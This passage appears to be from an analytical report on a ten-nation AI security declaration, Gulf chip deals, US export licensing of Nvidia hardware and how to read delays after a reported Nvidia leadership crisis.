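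The declaration proposes five working groups on policies that favor innovation; the use of AI in important industries; supply chain cooperation; "safe harbours" and security hubs; and security and resilience. It also calls on members to enforce their own protections more strongly. An Israeli official, Erez Askal, called the approach "Collaborative Sovereignty", meaning that countries keep control of their technology by relying on allies, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026).

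The declaration does not oblige Washington to sell chips to anyone. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes it as political cooperation without the legal obligations of a treaty, and any specific measures will depend on later decisions by the members. Its funding is also uncertain. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund and hoped the fund would also attract sovereign wealth. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full amount would be less than 1% of the reported $30 billion cost of Stargate UAE, so the Gulf members joined for access and influence rather than American money.

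The UAE's main gain from signing the San Francisco Declaration is probably a better answer to the suspicion that its data centers will leak technology to China. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) described the aim as combating the unauthorized transfer or misuse of technology. The declaration does not name China, but it covers illicit transfers and economic coercion, and by signing it the UAE publicly accepted that chips and know-how need protection. A working group on security could also develop the common standards that Elizabeth Dent wanted for the Gulf, though not for the whole region, because Saudi Arabia did not sign.

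The signing is weak evidence that cooperation continued regardless of Nvidia's troubles. Ten governments do not write a joint text in three days, so they must have agreed on most of it before Huang resigned. Nvidia is not a party, and the commitments require little of the signatories. If anything, a scandal over a suspected foreign intelligence operation made an agreement on protecting technology more attractive. The signing does show that the UAE and Qatar saw no reason to pull out, which is unsurprising.

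Singapore is a much better test of what membership of Pax Silica is worth. It signed the declaration as a trusted partner on 15 November, and the next day BIS filed the rule that treats it as a diversion risk and requires licences for many chip shipments there. The State Department's friendly gestures therefore do not protect a country from BIS or the White House officials who directed the rule. The new requirement does not cover the UAE, but Singapore's treatment suggests that membership was not the reason.

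### What a few weeks can show

Customers and reporters would probably have noticed a sudden break between the resignation and early December, such as Nvidia stopping deliveries to the Gulf or BIS withdrawing G42's exemption. The quick changes that occurred, such as the new compliance checks and the remote access rule, came from Nvidia's board and the US government, and Huang's return did not undo them.

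It was too early in those few weeks to identify ordinary delays, because the relevant deadlines had not passed. EconoTimes reported that Humain planned to start installing its Blackwell chips in the last quarter of 2026 and that G42 expected the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE to operate within the year, so both companies had until 31 December. Nvidia had to supply the chips well in advance, so even a missed deadline would more likely result from problems with construction or earlier shipments than from the eleven days in November.

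Later delays will be hard to trace to the crisis. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the UAE was already breaking up its planned ten-square-mile campus because of the threat from Iran. If an Abu Dhabi building opens six months late in 2028, G42 could blame the redesign, the war, a licence or the chip shortage, and each explanation might be partly true.

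Saudi Arabia may provide a clearer test. Humain's next large batch of chips, the Vera Rubin systems for its US customer, is due by June 2027 and probably needs a new licence. If the building and the money are ready but the licence is missing, the US government will be causing the delay. Showing that officials hesitated because of Nvidia, and not because of Humain's Chinese partners, would still require documents or testimony from them.
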